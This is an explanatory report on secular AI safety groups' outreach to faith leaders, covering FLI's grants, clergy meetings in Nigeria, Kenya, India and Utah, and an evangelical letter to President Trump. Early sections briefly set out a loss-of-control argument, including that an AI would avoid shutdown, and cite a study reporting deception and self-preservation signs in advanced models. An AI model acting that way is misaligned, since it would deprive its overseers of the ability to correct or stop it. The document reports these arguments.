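# Outreach by AI safety organizations to faith communities and religious leaders

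## AI safety organizations and why they seek out religious leaders

Since about 2024, secular AI safety organizations have been courting churches, mosques, synagogues and temples. These organizations are non-profits whose main aim is to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. They want to reach faith leaders, meaning pastors, priests, imams, rabbis, bishops, heads of religious associations and others who speak with authority in a religious community. The organizations give grants, hold meetings, organize and publicize open letters, and produce study materials for congregations. Much of this happens in the United States, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the most active of the groups, has also met clergy in Nigeria, Kenya, India, Britain and the Vatican.

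### The argument about extinction

The argument that motivates these groups starts with the goals of AI companies. Several of these companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a human expert. Some also want to build superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms all humans at most intellectual tasks. Perrigo reported in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that by May 2025 the biggest technology companies all believed AGI was possible.

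Another concern is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Engineers train modern AI systems on examples and rewards, then test what they do, rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. Safety groups argue that nobody knows how to use this method to ensure that a system much cleverer than its makers will keep to the goals they intended. They also argue that the makers could not count on switching it off, since a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down before it finishes.

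William Jones, who leads FLI's work with religions, goes further in *God, Humanity and AI* (2025), an essay for the Adventist magazine *Liberty*. He tells readers that superhuman autonomous systems would be uncontrollable "by nature", and cites a study that found warning signs in advanced models, including deception and self-preservation. If nobody could ever control such systems, that is a case for never building them. The campaigners of PauseAI US argue instead from the fact that nobody yet knows how, and ask that no powerful systems be built until people know how to keep them safe.

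A company whose leaders are frightened of AI still has a reason to keep developing it if they expect a rival to build it first. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects*, which invites applications for its grants to religious groups, describes a corporate race that brings new risks for which the world is "almost entirely unprepared".

The argument continues that an uncontrolled superintelligence could cause human extinction, even without hating anyone, if it needed land, energy or materials that people also need and was better than people at getting them. PauseAI US puts the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans at 1 in 6, citing surveys of thousands of AI researchers. This figure is weak evidence of the true odds because it summarizes opinions about something that has never happened, but it does suggest that the worry extends well beyond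 campaigners. Jones also offers believers a slower version, in which people hand over one decision after another, without any machine seizing control, until they have little left to decide.

Many people reject this argument. Perrigo described a White House AI team in 2025 stacked with advisers who dismissed the idea that a smarter-than-human system might escape control. Someone can also accept every other step and still expect engineers to solve the control problem along the way, and most of the serious disagreement is probably about this point.

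Many of these arguments first took shape in the rationalist community, a network that grew up around the website LessWrong. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, has been a major source of people and money for AI safety. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people could live in it. Longtermists consider extinction worse than the deaths it involves, since it also prevents later generations from existing. Transhumanism is the hope of using technology to surpass human biological limits, including death. Jones attacks transhumanism by name as the leading belief behind the pursuit of AGI. Some religious critics are suspicious of effective altruism.

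### Who does the outreach

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, describes its purpose as steering transformative technology towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks. Its *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* describes the aim of its work with religions as helping religious groups voice their own concerns and hopes about AI. William Jones, a member of FLI's staff, trained in English rather than theology, taking a first at Cambridge in 2021, according to his staff profile, *William Jones*.

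His American colleague Brian Boyd, FLI's U.S. Faith Liaison, holds degrees in philosophy and theology from Notre Dame and Oxford, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Brian J. A. Boyd*. He told Camosy, in *One theologian's work on a Catholic approach to AI*, that he had taught Catholic social teaching at a seminary in New Orleans. He had also joined a programme that introduced Catholic scholars to transhumanism through meetings with people including a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and a surgeon for the brain-implant company Neuralink. He came away feeling "like an athlete on the sideline". He now flies out most weeks to see groups such as evangelicals in California or Episcopalians in North Carolina, and he describes the work as listening and learning as well as serving as a resource.

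The much younger Alliance for Secure AI launched in June 2025 to educate the public, policymakers and journalists about advanced AI, with Brendan Steinhauser as chief executive, according to the International Business Times' *Shifting the Narrative*. Its religious branch, Faith Leaders for Secure AI, is a coalition open to clergy and theologians across traditions. The Alliance's draft web page for the coalition, *Faith Leaders for Secure AI*, lists Michael Grayston, a pastor in the Austin area of Texas, as the "founding voice". Members can sign publicly or just receive a digest.

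Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a policy advocacy group, and its contact with clergy follows the legislative calendar. MacKenzie's *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption* publicized a November 2025 letter, led by a separate coalition called Word & Wisdom, in which 43 faith leaders opposed preemption, meaning a federal law or rule that blocks states from regulating AI. ARI seems to have had its own group by April 2026. The Institute for Family Studies' *Faith leaders* (2026) quotes faith leaders on AI decision-making and describes them as "organized by" ARI.

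The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is only loosely an AI safety organization, since it works on technology and security in general. In October 2025 it started a joint project with AI and Faith, a multifaith network of scholars and professionals. According to IST's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025), the project has FLI's support and is meant to give pastors, imams and religious educators practical tools. The pilot covers evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle, according to IST's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*.

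AI and Faith predates the outreach by AI safety organizations and differs from it in character. Its listed experts include an Eastern Orthodox economist in Geneva and a computer scientist with a degree from the University of Qom in Iran. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* notes that the network also advises technology companies on ethics, and quotes its executive director, Cootsona, on his conversations with Anthropic staff.

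These five efforts overlap. FLI supports the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) project and ran a workshop with AI and Faith in 2024. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI sits on the project's thirteen-member steering committee, which IST announced in *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* (2026).

Three of the most vocal organizations on extinction risk from AI appear to have no programme for religious communities. None is documented at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ControlAI or PauseAI, though any of them may know individual clergy. MIRI did technical research until about 2022, then turned to raising the alarm, as it explained to donors (MIRI, 2025). This led to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for policymakers and the general public. ControlAI focuses on lawmakers and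 on citizens who write to them, and reports more than 195,000 messages sent. PauseAI has built local groups in more than 15 countries.

### Why religious leaders

PauseAI has given the clearest account of the problem that religious outreach might solve. A member of the European Parliament told its organizers that she agreed with them but could not act without public support. PauseAI concluded that politicians have no constituency that cares about existential risk. Congregations might fill this gap because they are already constituencies.

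The Future of Life Institute (FLI) bases its case for outreach on the size of faith communities. It says that about 84% of the world's population "believes in or subscribes to what might be called a traditional religion", while the people making momentous decisions about AI hold "extremely unrepresentative beliefs". FLI gives no source for the 84%. The figure matches an old Pew Research Center estimate that 16% of humanity was unaffiliated with any religion in 2010, but Pew has since replaced that estimate. In *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020*, Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues (2025) find that 75.8% of people identified with a religion in 2020. The gap between the two figures is roughly 640 million people.

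Hardly any of that gap comes from people losing their faith. Under the new method, the religious share was already 76.7% in 2010. Most of the difference comes from China, where Pew once combined questions about identity, belief and practice and classed 52% of the population as unaffiliated. It now uses only a question about formal religious identity, which raises the figure for the same year to 87%. The narrower question misses people who venerate the Buddha or make offerings to deities without considering themselves members of a religion, so FLI could defend a number somewhat above 76% if it means to count belief. Its other wording, that most people "participate" in a traditional religion, would be harder to defend, because Pew counts anyone who claims a religious identity, whether or not they ever attend a service. Jones's talk to the Religion Communicators Council's *Perspectives of Traditional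 Religions on Positive AI Futures* series in December 2025 still used the 84% figure, six months after Pew published its revision. The number needs correcting, but three quarters is still most of the world, so FLI's point about representation holds.

The American figures matter more to groups that lobby in Washington, and they have changed faster. Hackett and colleagues put Christians at 64.0% of the US population in 2020, down from 78.3% ten years earlier. Yet white evangelicals alone make up roughly a quarter of American voters, according to *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (Chow, 2025), and they belong to the coalition of a president whose administration wants light regulation. Chris MacKenzie, ARI's head of communications, told Chow that some members of Congress, "especially on the right, are really guided by their faith", and that faith leaders have a real impact when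 they speak to them. This influence is the most practical of the reasons given for the outreach, and it explains why an organization with no religious purpose would put effort into clergy when it could hire more lobbyists.

AI safety organizations repeatedly cite religious leaders' trust and regular contact with their communities, which few campaign groups can match. Institute for Security and Technology staff describe clergy as among the most trusted voices their project could reach. The Alliance for Secure AI points out that pastors speak every week to communities that lawmakers rarely reach, across generations and political coalitions.

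The last stated reason is moral authority. FLI wants religious leaders to draw red lines by declaring that certain kinds or uses of AI must never be built or allowed. The Alliance for Secure AI compares pastors to the prophet Ezekiel, whom God appointed as a watchman. There is some tension in FLI's version, because it praises religions as institutions that have long cultivated wisdom but also describes pastors, priests, rabbis and imams as "largely under-informed and unequipped" on AI. Both can be true, but a group that holds both views will end up teaching religious leaders as well as listening to them, and FLI refers its grant applicants to its own position on AI so that they can "assess alignment".

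### Religious statements before 2024, and the outreach since

Faith leaders took up the subject without prompting. In April 2019 the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, released an Evangelical Statement of Principles on AI with twelve articles and about 65 initial signers. Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) recounts that the signers denied that humans "can or should cede our moral accountability" to any AI. They also condemned the use of AI for sexual pleasure and manipulative data collection. David Brenner, a founding member of AI and Faith, called the statement a pioneering move, stronger on theology than on the practical problems of new technology.

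The 2019 signers were calm about the question that most troubles AI safety organizations, whether AI could cause human extinction. They wrote, "We do not fear what is to come", and denied that anything humans create could supplant humanity as God's image-bearers. Their article on moral accountability is compatible with a warning about loss of control, but their closing article is hard to reconcile with a warning about extinction. An evangelical who takes the closing article at face value has grounds to doubt that extinction could happen.

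The Vatican followed in 2020 with the Rome Call for AI Ethics. In June 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed its own resolution. The line that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes, about the need to "proactively engage and shape" new technologies before they affect churches, closely follows the 2019 wording.

Thirty British faith leaders met to discuss AI that autumn, around the time of the government's AI Safety Summit. Sajid Javid, a former home secretary, chaired the meeting, with support from the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life. Google, an AI company, hosted it about six months before FLI published its first religious essay. After the meeting, participants wrote to the science minister, Michelle Donelan. According to Christian Today's *Christians join faith leaders in raising ethical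 concerns about artificial intelligence*, they warned of "arguably existential questions" and of short-term commercial interests winning out, asked for ethical guidelines and accountability, and admitted that faith communities lacked AI literacy. They also planned a commission on AI for faith groups and civil society.

That essay, a Hindu perspective, appeared on 20 May 2024. Catholic, Jewish and Islamic essays had appeared by September, and a Buddhist one followed in January 2025. FLI held its first workshops in July 2024, in Cambridge and Washington. By the end of that year, its staff had visited the Vatican and helped organize a meeting of Christian and Muslim leaders in Abuja.

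In 2025 the work became more political and more groups joined. In May, FLI representatives gave journalists a letter from evangelical leaders to President Trump, and in July FLI supported a consultation in Nairobi for twenty-five African bishops and archbishops. The IST project and the ARI-backed letter on preemption came in the autumn. FLI has since awarded its grants to religious projects on several continents. In June 2026, a month after Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, FLI's religion team brought computer scientists, policy specialists and leaders of several faiths together in Washington to discuss it (Vish and Khan, *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together*, 2026). The Alliance for Secure AI scheduled its coalition's first online gathering for 23 June, and its event page, *Virtual Convening*, listed 59 sign-ups.

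## Grants to religious organizations

Until 2026, FLI funded religious work through a grant programme open to all kinds of civic groups or through support it arranged case by case. It then created a separate programme for religious work, worth up to $1.5 million, and chose 16 projects.

### Grants before 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* offered up to $5 million, in grants of $100,000 to $500,000, for projects to educate or organize particular sections of the public. The first deadline was 4 February 2025. Like PauseAI, FLI argued that lawmakers who understood the risks felt too little public pressure to act. It wanted experienced organizers to build that pressure within groups people already belonged to, including religious, professional and socioeconomic groups.

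Two of the fourteen grants went to religious work. One paid for the curriculum that the Institute for Security and Technology and AI and Faith are developing for churches and mosques. The other went to Engaged Buddhists for Responsible AI, to "map the Buddhist landscape's potential for AI safety engagement". Jundo, a priest whom the group had invited to join, wrote in the post *Engaged Buddhists for Responsible AI* that it wanted to prepare Buddhist communities and institutions to take part in the debate on AI safety and ethics.

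The philosopher Peter Hershock is a founding member of the group, according to American University's *Peter D. Hershock, East-West Center*. He also helps lead the Buddhism and AI Initiative, which FLI supports, according to Scammell's *The Buddhism and AI Initiative*. The group and the initiative are probably the same effort, since FLI's grant lists include only one Buddhist project.

Chris Scammell was previously chief operating officer of Conjecture, an AI safety company, and he announced the initiative on LessWrong and an effective altruism forum, according to Religion News Service's *A new group of Buddhist technologists is working to shape the future of AI* (2025). His colleagues, who include a chaplain and a former digital strategist for the Dalai Lama's Mind & Life Institute, have stronger Buddhist credentials. Scammell described the aim as getting Buddhism "up to speed" on AI as a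 "stakeholder group", which is also how FLI talks about the people it wants to reach.

The team then talked with more than 100 Buddhists, and all of them expressed some concern about AI. However, most of them spoke English, and the team acknowledged in *What 100+ Buddhists Think About AI* that it had mainly found people already interested in technology and social issues. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence of what Buddhists in general think. The conversations are more useful for the purpose FLI had funded, which was to identify Buddhists who might take part and learn what worries them.

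The Future of Life Institute (FLI) arranged other support case by case. It backed the Christian Council of Nigeria's consultation with Muslim leaders in Abuja in 2024, according to Tribune Online's *Religious leaders lead conversation on Nigeria AI journey*. The All Africa Conference of Churches announced FLI as joint host of the consultation for African bishops in Nairobi (AACC, 2025). FLI describes its contribution there as "support and expertise", which could mean staff time as much as money.

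FLI's Nigerian connection lasted into 2026. In February, the Christian Council's general secretary, Evans Onyemara, said that the council had partnered with FLI to build awareness of AI among religious leaders. He was speaking in Lagos at a training day for journalists held by the Nigeria Religious Coalition on Artificial Intelligence (EnviroNews Nigeria, 2026).

### The terms of the 2026 call

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) set a single deadline of 2 February 2026 for its religious projects programme and planned to decide by May. Applicants could ask for $30,000 to $300,000, and FLI expected most to ask for $100,000 to $150,000. Universities, seminaries, religious charities and publications, and religious projects inside secular non-profits could apply from any country, but they had to apply in English. Confidential expert reviewers judged applications on relevance and expected impact.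 FLI does not say whether the reviewers included theologians.

FLI gave priority to projects that could show an effect within a year, because AI is developing so fast. This timeline suits a podcast or a series of workshops better than the slow work of settling a denomination's doctrine. A church whose governing assembly meets every few years could hardly promise a binding statement in that time.

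Recipients could spend the money on hiring organizers, holding events, running social media campaigns or studying religious opinion. They could not use it to lobby "as defined in US law", support political candidates or promote positions unrelated to AI. The ban on lobbying still allows some policy advocacy, because US tax law applies the term mainly to attempts to influence particular legislation. A grantee could therefore pay for a study series arguing that governments should restrict AI, but not for a campaign asking members to call their senators about a bill. FLI lists "policy efforts" among the work it might fund.

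Projects could run for up to three years, but FLI formally awards only the first year's money. Later payments are at its discretion and depend on "satisfactory progress". FLI's 2025 programme also awarded money one year at a time and required satisfactory progress, but its terms did not mention discretion. The wording of the religious call makes a grantee's later funding less secure. A seminary that hires a lecturer with the first year's money may hesitate to publish a conclusion that FLI would dislike, even if nobody at FLI would hold it against the seminary. There is no record yet of how FLI uses this discretion with these grantees, because decisions on their second year should not be due until 2027.

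### How far the call steers applicants

FLI required every proposal to set out moral red lines, but said it was "obviously up to each group to decide what their red lines are". A group could therefore have met the requirement by proposing a ban on AI-written sermons or on chatbots that imitate the dead. The requirement would have been hard to meet honestly for a group that considered every use of AI acceptable in some circumstances.

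The examples in the call are less open than the rule, and they indicate which views the Future of Life Institute (FLI) favors. Both concern superintelligence. The first is the evangelical letter to President Trump of May 2025, which supported AI tools that cure diseases but rejected "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". The second is an appeal to Pope Leo XIV from a Vatican workshop in September 2025. FLI lists its president, Max Tegmark, among the workshop's participants and notes that the appeal called for a ban on developing superintelligence. FLI also writes in the call that religious bodies need to draw red lines "above all, to avoid systems that are uncontrollable".

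FLI also built its own view of the AI industry into the questions it put to applicants. The title treats "the AGI race" as a fact. Under the heading "Goals", FLI asks how religions should reckon with the plans of Silicon Valley's leaders, then describes those plans as including "the rejection of traditional morality", power for "an unrepresentative secular elite" and "the aim to create an AI god". Monotheists already know what their traditions think of making a god. A more open question would have been whether the aims of AI companies conflict with a tradition's teaching at all. Some theologians might have answered that building powerful tools is a proper use of human gifts.

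The religious call's language about "the race to create AI gods" probably appealed to believers, some of whom use such language unprompted. But it defined the problem before any project started. In its 2025 programme, FLI had gone further and warned that it was unlikely to fund projects "dismissive of the enormous implications and risks" of uncontrollable AI. FLI left this warning out of the religious call, but a sceptic could have drawn the same conclusion from the language and not applied. Such wording can therefore influence which projects are proposed without changing any applicant's mind.

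On everything after the diagnosis, applicants had a good deal of freedom. FLI suggested eight areas of concern, and extinction appears in the heading of only one of them, together with the replacement of people by machines. The others cover:

- the goals of AI's leaders
- religious liberty
- representation of religious views
- work
- positive futures
- protection of vulnerable people
- community life

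On the topic of positive futures, FLI accepts that a group might pursue good outcomes by adopting technology as well as by governing it. Applicants also chose their own audience and format, and they did not have to discuss extinction.

The effective altruism movement's online opportunities board also listed FLI's call, under the title *Request for Proposals, Religious Projects*, and filed it under both "Building effective altruism" and AI safety. The first label is odd for a fund meant for churches and mosques, but it shows only how the board classified the call and is not evidence that FLI wanted to recruit believers into effective altruism.

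### The sixteen projects

The Future of Life Institute says its winners represent "most major world religions". Eleven of the sixteen projects are wholly Christian, and a twelfth brings Christian and Muslim leaders together in Africa. Two are Islamic, one is Hindu and one is Jewish. Buddhists received a grant in 2025 but none in this round.

Six of the Christian projects are run by organizations in the United States or aimed at audiences there, and three of these are evangelical. One will teach churches about AI's abilities and risks through small groups and the media. Wheaton College, in Illinois, will write a curriculum for pastors on the spiritual and psychological dangers of "social AI", which includes chatbots people treat as companions. The third evangelical grant went to The Gospel Coalition, a large evangelical website, for a podcast, a retreat for fellows, its women's conference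 and training for ministry leaders. That grant has since led to a dispute, and WORLD's *The Gospel Coalition confirms grant from anti-AI nonprofit* (2026) reported in September that the coalition had confirmed it.

The other three American grants went to different branches of Christianity. A Presbyterian project will produce media resources and hold monthly online sessions for clergy and congregations. New Polity, a Catholic media organization, will hold an event in Washington called "Magnificent Humanity", the English name of Pope Leo's encyclical. New Polity's grant summary is the most combative of the sixteen, with a promise to "unite Catholics opposed to inhuman powerful AI". Organized Intelligence, the Latter-day Saint initiative that held a 2025 conference in Salt Lake City, will hold another conference, work on a "Magna Carta of AI" and start a multifaith council in Utah.

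In Europe, one project will help Catholic leaders understand AI. Another brings together scholars from the Ecumenical Patriarchate and the Serbian, Romanian, Bulgarian and Polish Orthodox churches to study how AI affects persons, children and families. A second Orthodox project, with no stated location, will draw on scripture and the early Church Fathers to teach the faithful. Two more Christian projects are worldwide, one for evangelical leaders and the other for a network of about 350 churches from more than 120 countries.

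The projects elsewhere tend to focus on formal statements. A coalition of Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa will write a declaration of Islamic principles for AI, and an Indian project will seek a consensus statement reflecting Hindu and wider Indian spirituality. A project in Pakistan will connect traditional Islamic knowledge with current technology to give ethical guidance. The Jewish project, from the Reform movement, will inform rabbis about AI and study its effects on social justice. It also plans to look for "political education opportunities", which may be hard to distinguish from lobbying.

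FLI already had ties to some of these communities. It had funded Organized Intelligence before, and it had worked with church councils, Muslim leaders and a Hindu organization in areas covered by the African and Indian projects. The summaries of those projects do not name these earlier partners as the recipients.

### What the project summaries leave out

FLI publishes a summary of one or two sentences for each project. The table counts how many of the sixteen contain each subject.

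| Subject | Summaries | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0 | None |
| Loss of control | 0 | None |
| "Red lines" | 1 | Worldwide network of churches |
| "Moral boundaries" | 2 | Orthodox teaching project; Indian project |
| Child safety | 1 | Presbyterian sessions |
| Effects on children, without the word "safety" | 1 | Orthodox scholars in Europe |
| Teaching, training or informing people about AI | 9 | Presbyterian, Gospel Coalition, Orthodox teaching, African, Middle Eastern, US evangelical, Reform Jewish, European Catholic and Wheaton projects |

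Eight of the nine teaching projects cover AI broadly, while Wheaton's covers one kind of product. There would be eleven teaching projects if the count included the Pakistani project and the worldwide evangelical one, which offer "guidance" rather than teaching.

A few phrases could refer to extinction or loss of control. The Presbyterian sessions will cover topics "from child safety to existential questions". Those questions could include human survival, but FLI uses the same term on its page about religion for matters such as work, purpose and what it means to be human. The worldwide network of churches wants AI governance that "mitigates the risks of advanced AI", which could include loss of control or mean something much milder.

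The summaries are so short that a topic's absence from one is weak evidence that the project leaves it out. FLI required every proposal to include red lines, but the phrase appears in only one summary, or three if "moral boundaries" counts. If the successful applicants met this requirement, most of the summaries omit something that was in the proposal. Some may also omit extinction where the proposal covered it.

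The Gospel Coalition's summary refers only to "theologically sound use of AI", and the page for its FLI-supported podcast, *Silicon Spiritualities*, covers what turning to AI reveals about people's desires, fears and hopes. But The Gospel Coalition also published an hour-long interview with the podcast's host, Christopher Watkin, which included about six minutes on "AI, existential risk, and the problem of the human heart". Existential risk usually means a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. The interview covered it as one topic among many, with a spiritual explanation.

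In its earlier 2025 programme, however, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) described one secular grantee's work as preventing "superintelligence advancement", another's as raising awareness of risks from "superhuman AI systems", and a third's as spreading the message that nobody should build powerful AI before knowing how to keep it safe. FLI is evidently willing to state such aims in a summary when they are a project's main purpose. None of the sixteen religious summaries includes anything similar, which suggests that few of these projects, and perhaps none, have extinction or loss of control as their main subject.

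The religious grantees' projects do not focus closely on human extinction, the outcome FLI most wants to prevent. But extinction was also a small part of FLI's call for proposals, so the grantees have not departed from what FLI agreed to fund. FLI seems to have paid for religious leaders to become informed and organized, in the hope that many of them will come to share its fears. It has not published the applications it rejected, so outsiders cannot tell whether it turned down proposals that focused more on extinction or received hardly any.

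### How much money changed hands

FLI's list of the sixteen winners gives no amounts, but the terms of the call imply a total between $480,000 (sixteen grants at the $30,000 minimum) and $1.5 million (the maximum for the programme). If FLI spent the full $1.5 million, the average grant was just under $94,000, less than it had expected most applicants to request. Its list for the 2025 programme also gives no amounts for the Buddhist project or the one by the Institute for Security and Technology and AI and Faith, although the stated minimum for that programme was $100,000.

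FLI has published a grant amount for one religious grantee. Its *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026) records a recommended grant of $174,000 for Organized Intelligence. This was probably the initiative's earlier grant, not its award under the 2026 call, because the description closely follows the one in FLI's *2025 Grants*, which lists awards made mostly outside its calls for proposals. The descriptions differ only in that *Faith Matters Foundation* refers to "Latter-day Saint voices" and doctrines, while *2025 Grants* refers to "global voices", calls the project "faith-informed" and does not mention Latter-day Saints.

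The Future of Life Institute (FLI) recommended a much larger grant, $550,000, to the Institute for Family Studies for a project on AI and the family (*Institute for Family Studies*, 2026). That is more than a third of the maximum for all sixteen religious projects combined. FLI does not describe the institute as religious, but the institute's work on marriage and parenting is likely to interest many of the same churchgoers.

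Grantees can also raise money elsewhere. The Gospel Coalition's *Give to TGC's AI Initiative* asks ordinary donors to help fund the same podcast that FLI supports, along with a book called *The AI Apocalypse*. In November 2026 the John Templeton Foundation gave the University of Notre Dame, a Catholic institution, $2.04 million to help academics develop courses on human flourishing in the age of AI (Heinzekehr, *John Templeton Foundation awards Institute for Ethics and the Common Good*). That grant is larger than FLI's entire religious programme. An American university can raise that much without naming any red lines for FLI, but a small Islamic project in Pakistan probably has fewer other funders to approach and so more reason to accept FLI's terms.

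## Meetings with clergy and the joint letters that follow

A meeting can put a religious position on record much sooner than a grant can, but most of the Future of Life Institute's meetings with clergy have not done so. The institute lists nine events between July 2024 and November 2025 and connects a public statement with three of them: a consultation in Abuja, a conference in Washington and a workshop at the Vatican.

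A joint statement needs someone to convene the group, brief it, write the text, find signers and take it to the press. FLI has done several of these jobs, in different combinations. It is usually hardest to establish who wrote the text.

### Nigeria and Kenya

The Christian Council of Nigeria's Institute of Church and Society organized the Abuja consultation of 19–21 November 2024, with FLI's support. The leaders met on behalf of the council and Jama'atu Nasril Islam (JNI), an umbrella body for Nigerian Muslims. FLI describes William Jones as a co-organizer.

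The resulting communiqué was mild, and Tribune Online reports no request in it to ban any kind of AI. According to the outlet, the leaders called AI "value-neutral" because its effects depend on how people govern and use it, and admitted that their communities knew too little about it. They recommended training, a role for clergy in policymaking, and government help with practical needs such as materials for computerized school exams.

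Five months later, the same partners did ask for a ban. At a press conference in Kaduna on 17 April 2025, JNI's secretary-general, Khalid Aliyu, spoke for the Nigerian Religious Coalition on Artificial Intelligence. He welcomed AI in agriculture, health and education, but said, "We should prohibit uncontrollable Artificial General Intelligence". He said it disempowers workers, undermines relationships and decreases human agency, but did not mention extinction.

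The News Agency of Nigeria's *Religious coalition seeks retrospection on questions around AI* (2025) lists FLI as a member of the coalition, and the Nigerian Tribune's *JNI, CCN seek involvement of religious bodies for AI development in Nigeria* includes it among the bodies making the call. FLI therefore joined the call as well as supporting the earlier meeting. Neither report names the call's writer. FLI often contrasts useful tools with uncontrollable AGI, so its staff probably influenced the part that draws this contrast. The warnings about idolatry and about misleading congregations could easily have come from the Nigerian partners.

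The ban's scope depends on which systems count as "uncontrollable." It covers every superhuman autonomous system if Jones is right that they can't be controlled, but very little if engineers solve the control problem.

The coalition's partners have since put more effort into gaining a role in policymaking. Auta's *Religious leaders seek inclusion in Nigeria's AI policy, demand ethical safeguards* describes a later meeting in Abuja, also supported by FLI, where Christian and Muslim leaders asked to help turn Nigeria's AI strategy into policy. Faruna Godwin, an AI safety engineer at the meeting, warned of "digital colonisation" by systems that ignore local languages. Auta mentions no call for a prohibition.

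The All Africa Conference of Churches (AACC) held a consultation with FLI in Nairobi on 8–9 July 2025. Kolade Fadahunsi, who directs the institute behind the Abuja meetings, also helped introduce this one. FLI calls the twenty-five participants bishops and archbishops, while AACC calls them church leaders. Jones presented the benefits of AI in health care, education, democracy and climate, then warned them against AGI. According to AACC, the dangers he named included concentrated power, catastrophic events, loss of human agency and "threats to religious leaders".

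The church leaders agreed to set up a permanent working group, run training programmes and add AI to seminary and Christian education courses, according to the World Council of Churches' *African church leaders explore artificial intelligence* (2025). They also planned policy briefs for governments and the African Union, and an African ethical framework for AI. AACC's director of programmes, Lesmore Gibson Ezekiel, told the World Council that the leaders worried that AI could disrupt human relations, and that he was troubled by young people using it for emotional therapy. Neither organization reports that the group called for a ban on AGI, although Jones had argued against AGI to them in person.

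### Meetings without a statement

The benefit to FLI of an event in Haridwar, in northern India, seems to have been access to officials. Chinmay Pandya of the All World Gayatri Pariwar, a Hindu movement, hosted it with FLI on 16 September 2025 as a preliminary to India's 2026 AI Impact Summit. The guests included the speaker of the lower house of parliament, the state's governor and chief minister, and the head of the government's IndiaAI programme. They met the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Skype's co-founder Jaan Tallinn, both prominent voices on extinction risk. FLI does not mention any joint text from the event.

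The Salt Lake City meeting of 3–4 November 2025 was for members of one church, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Organized Intelligence, FLI's Latter-day Saint grantee, brought scholars, technologists and religious leaders to the Church Office Building to discuss how their theology bears on the risks of AI. Jones welcomed the participants. Elder Gerrit Gong of the Quorum of the Twelve Apostles, one of the church's highest governing bodies, also spoke. FLI records no statement from this meeting either.

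In February 2026 a religious body convened an online panel about AGI, with FLI's president, Max Tegmark, as a guest. More than 200 people attended, according to the World Council of Churches' *Panel discussion focuses on risks of AI—and how faith communities respond* (2026). Tegmark compared technology to fire, which people welcome for cooking but oppose for burning down a neighbour's house. Antje Jackelén, a former archbishop of the Church of Sweden, said theologians should in principle welcome technology that relieves suffering, but asked who would benefit from it in the short and long run. The World Council does not report a joint position from the panel.

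### The evangelical letter to President Trump

The letter of 21 May 2025 came from two ministers with ties to President Trump. Rev. Johnnie Moore, president of the Congress of Christian Leaders and founder of a public relations firm, served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign. Rev. Samuel Rodriguez, who heads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, spoke at Trump's first inauguration.

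FLI was involved in the launch from the start. That day Tegmark joined Moore and Suhail Khan, an adviser to Microsoft on religious freedom, on a panel at the Catholic University of America in Washington. Jones moderated the panel, which was about religious liberty, and FLI notes that the letter was also launched at the event. Perrigo reported that FLI representatives shared the letter with journalists, and the text is on FLI's web domain, above a form for new signatures. Moore and Rodriguez planned to deliver the letter to the White House within days, according to The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*.

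In the full text, on the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), the signers first praise Trump as "the AI President" and say that Divine Providence has made him the world's leader to guide AI. They describe themselves as pro-science and in favour of economic growth, then warn of potential peril as AGI approaches. They cite Elon Musk, Bill Gates's prediction of mass unemployment, and a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI might plausibly end the world.

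The signers mainly ask Trump to convene an advisory council, or give the job to an existing body, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They want its members to include people of faith, ethicists and others whose main concern is not commercial. Later they plead against uncontrollable machines, which they contrast with useful tools, but they do not ask for a law, a treaty or a moratorium to prevent such machines.

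Just before this plea, they insist that the United States must win the AI race and that "there is no alternative". They also write, "We do not want to see the AI revolution slowing". Moore told The Christian Post that he was "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist". He wanted America to move faster than any other country, and he blamed "bad, paranoid policy" for stopping the growth of American nuclear power for thirty years.

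Whether these positions are compatible depends on the goal of the race. A country could win a race to build better medical and scientific tools without building a machine that escapes control. But Perrigo noted that Trump had embraced the idea of a race with China to reach AGI first. Winning that race could require the kind of machine the signers reject, and the signers never say which race they mean. A White House official could have quoted the letter in support of existing policy. FLI left out the mention of the race when it quoted the letter in its call for grant proposals.

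Nobody has published an account of how the letter was written. FLI calls it "Rev. Moore's evangelical leaders' AI letter", and Fox News reported that Moore and Rodriguez "spearheaded" it. The letter names no drafter. The praise for Trump and the demand to win sound much more like Moore than like FLI. The sentence on tools closely resembles what Tegmark said at the Vatican seven months earlier, when he asked the Catholic Church to draw a line between helpful AI tools and the pursuit of a "digital god". FLI may have suggested that sentence, or Moore may have picked up the idea from its staff. FLI's work on the launch and publicity is on record, but there is no direct evidence that it wrote any of the text.

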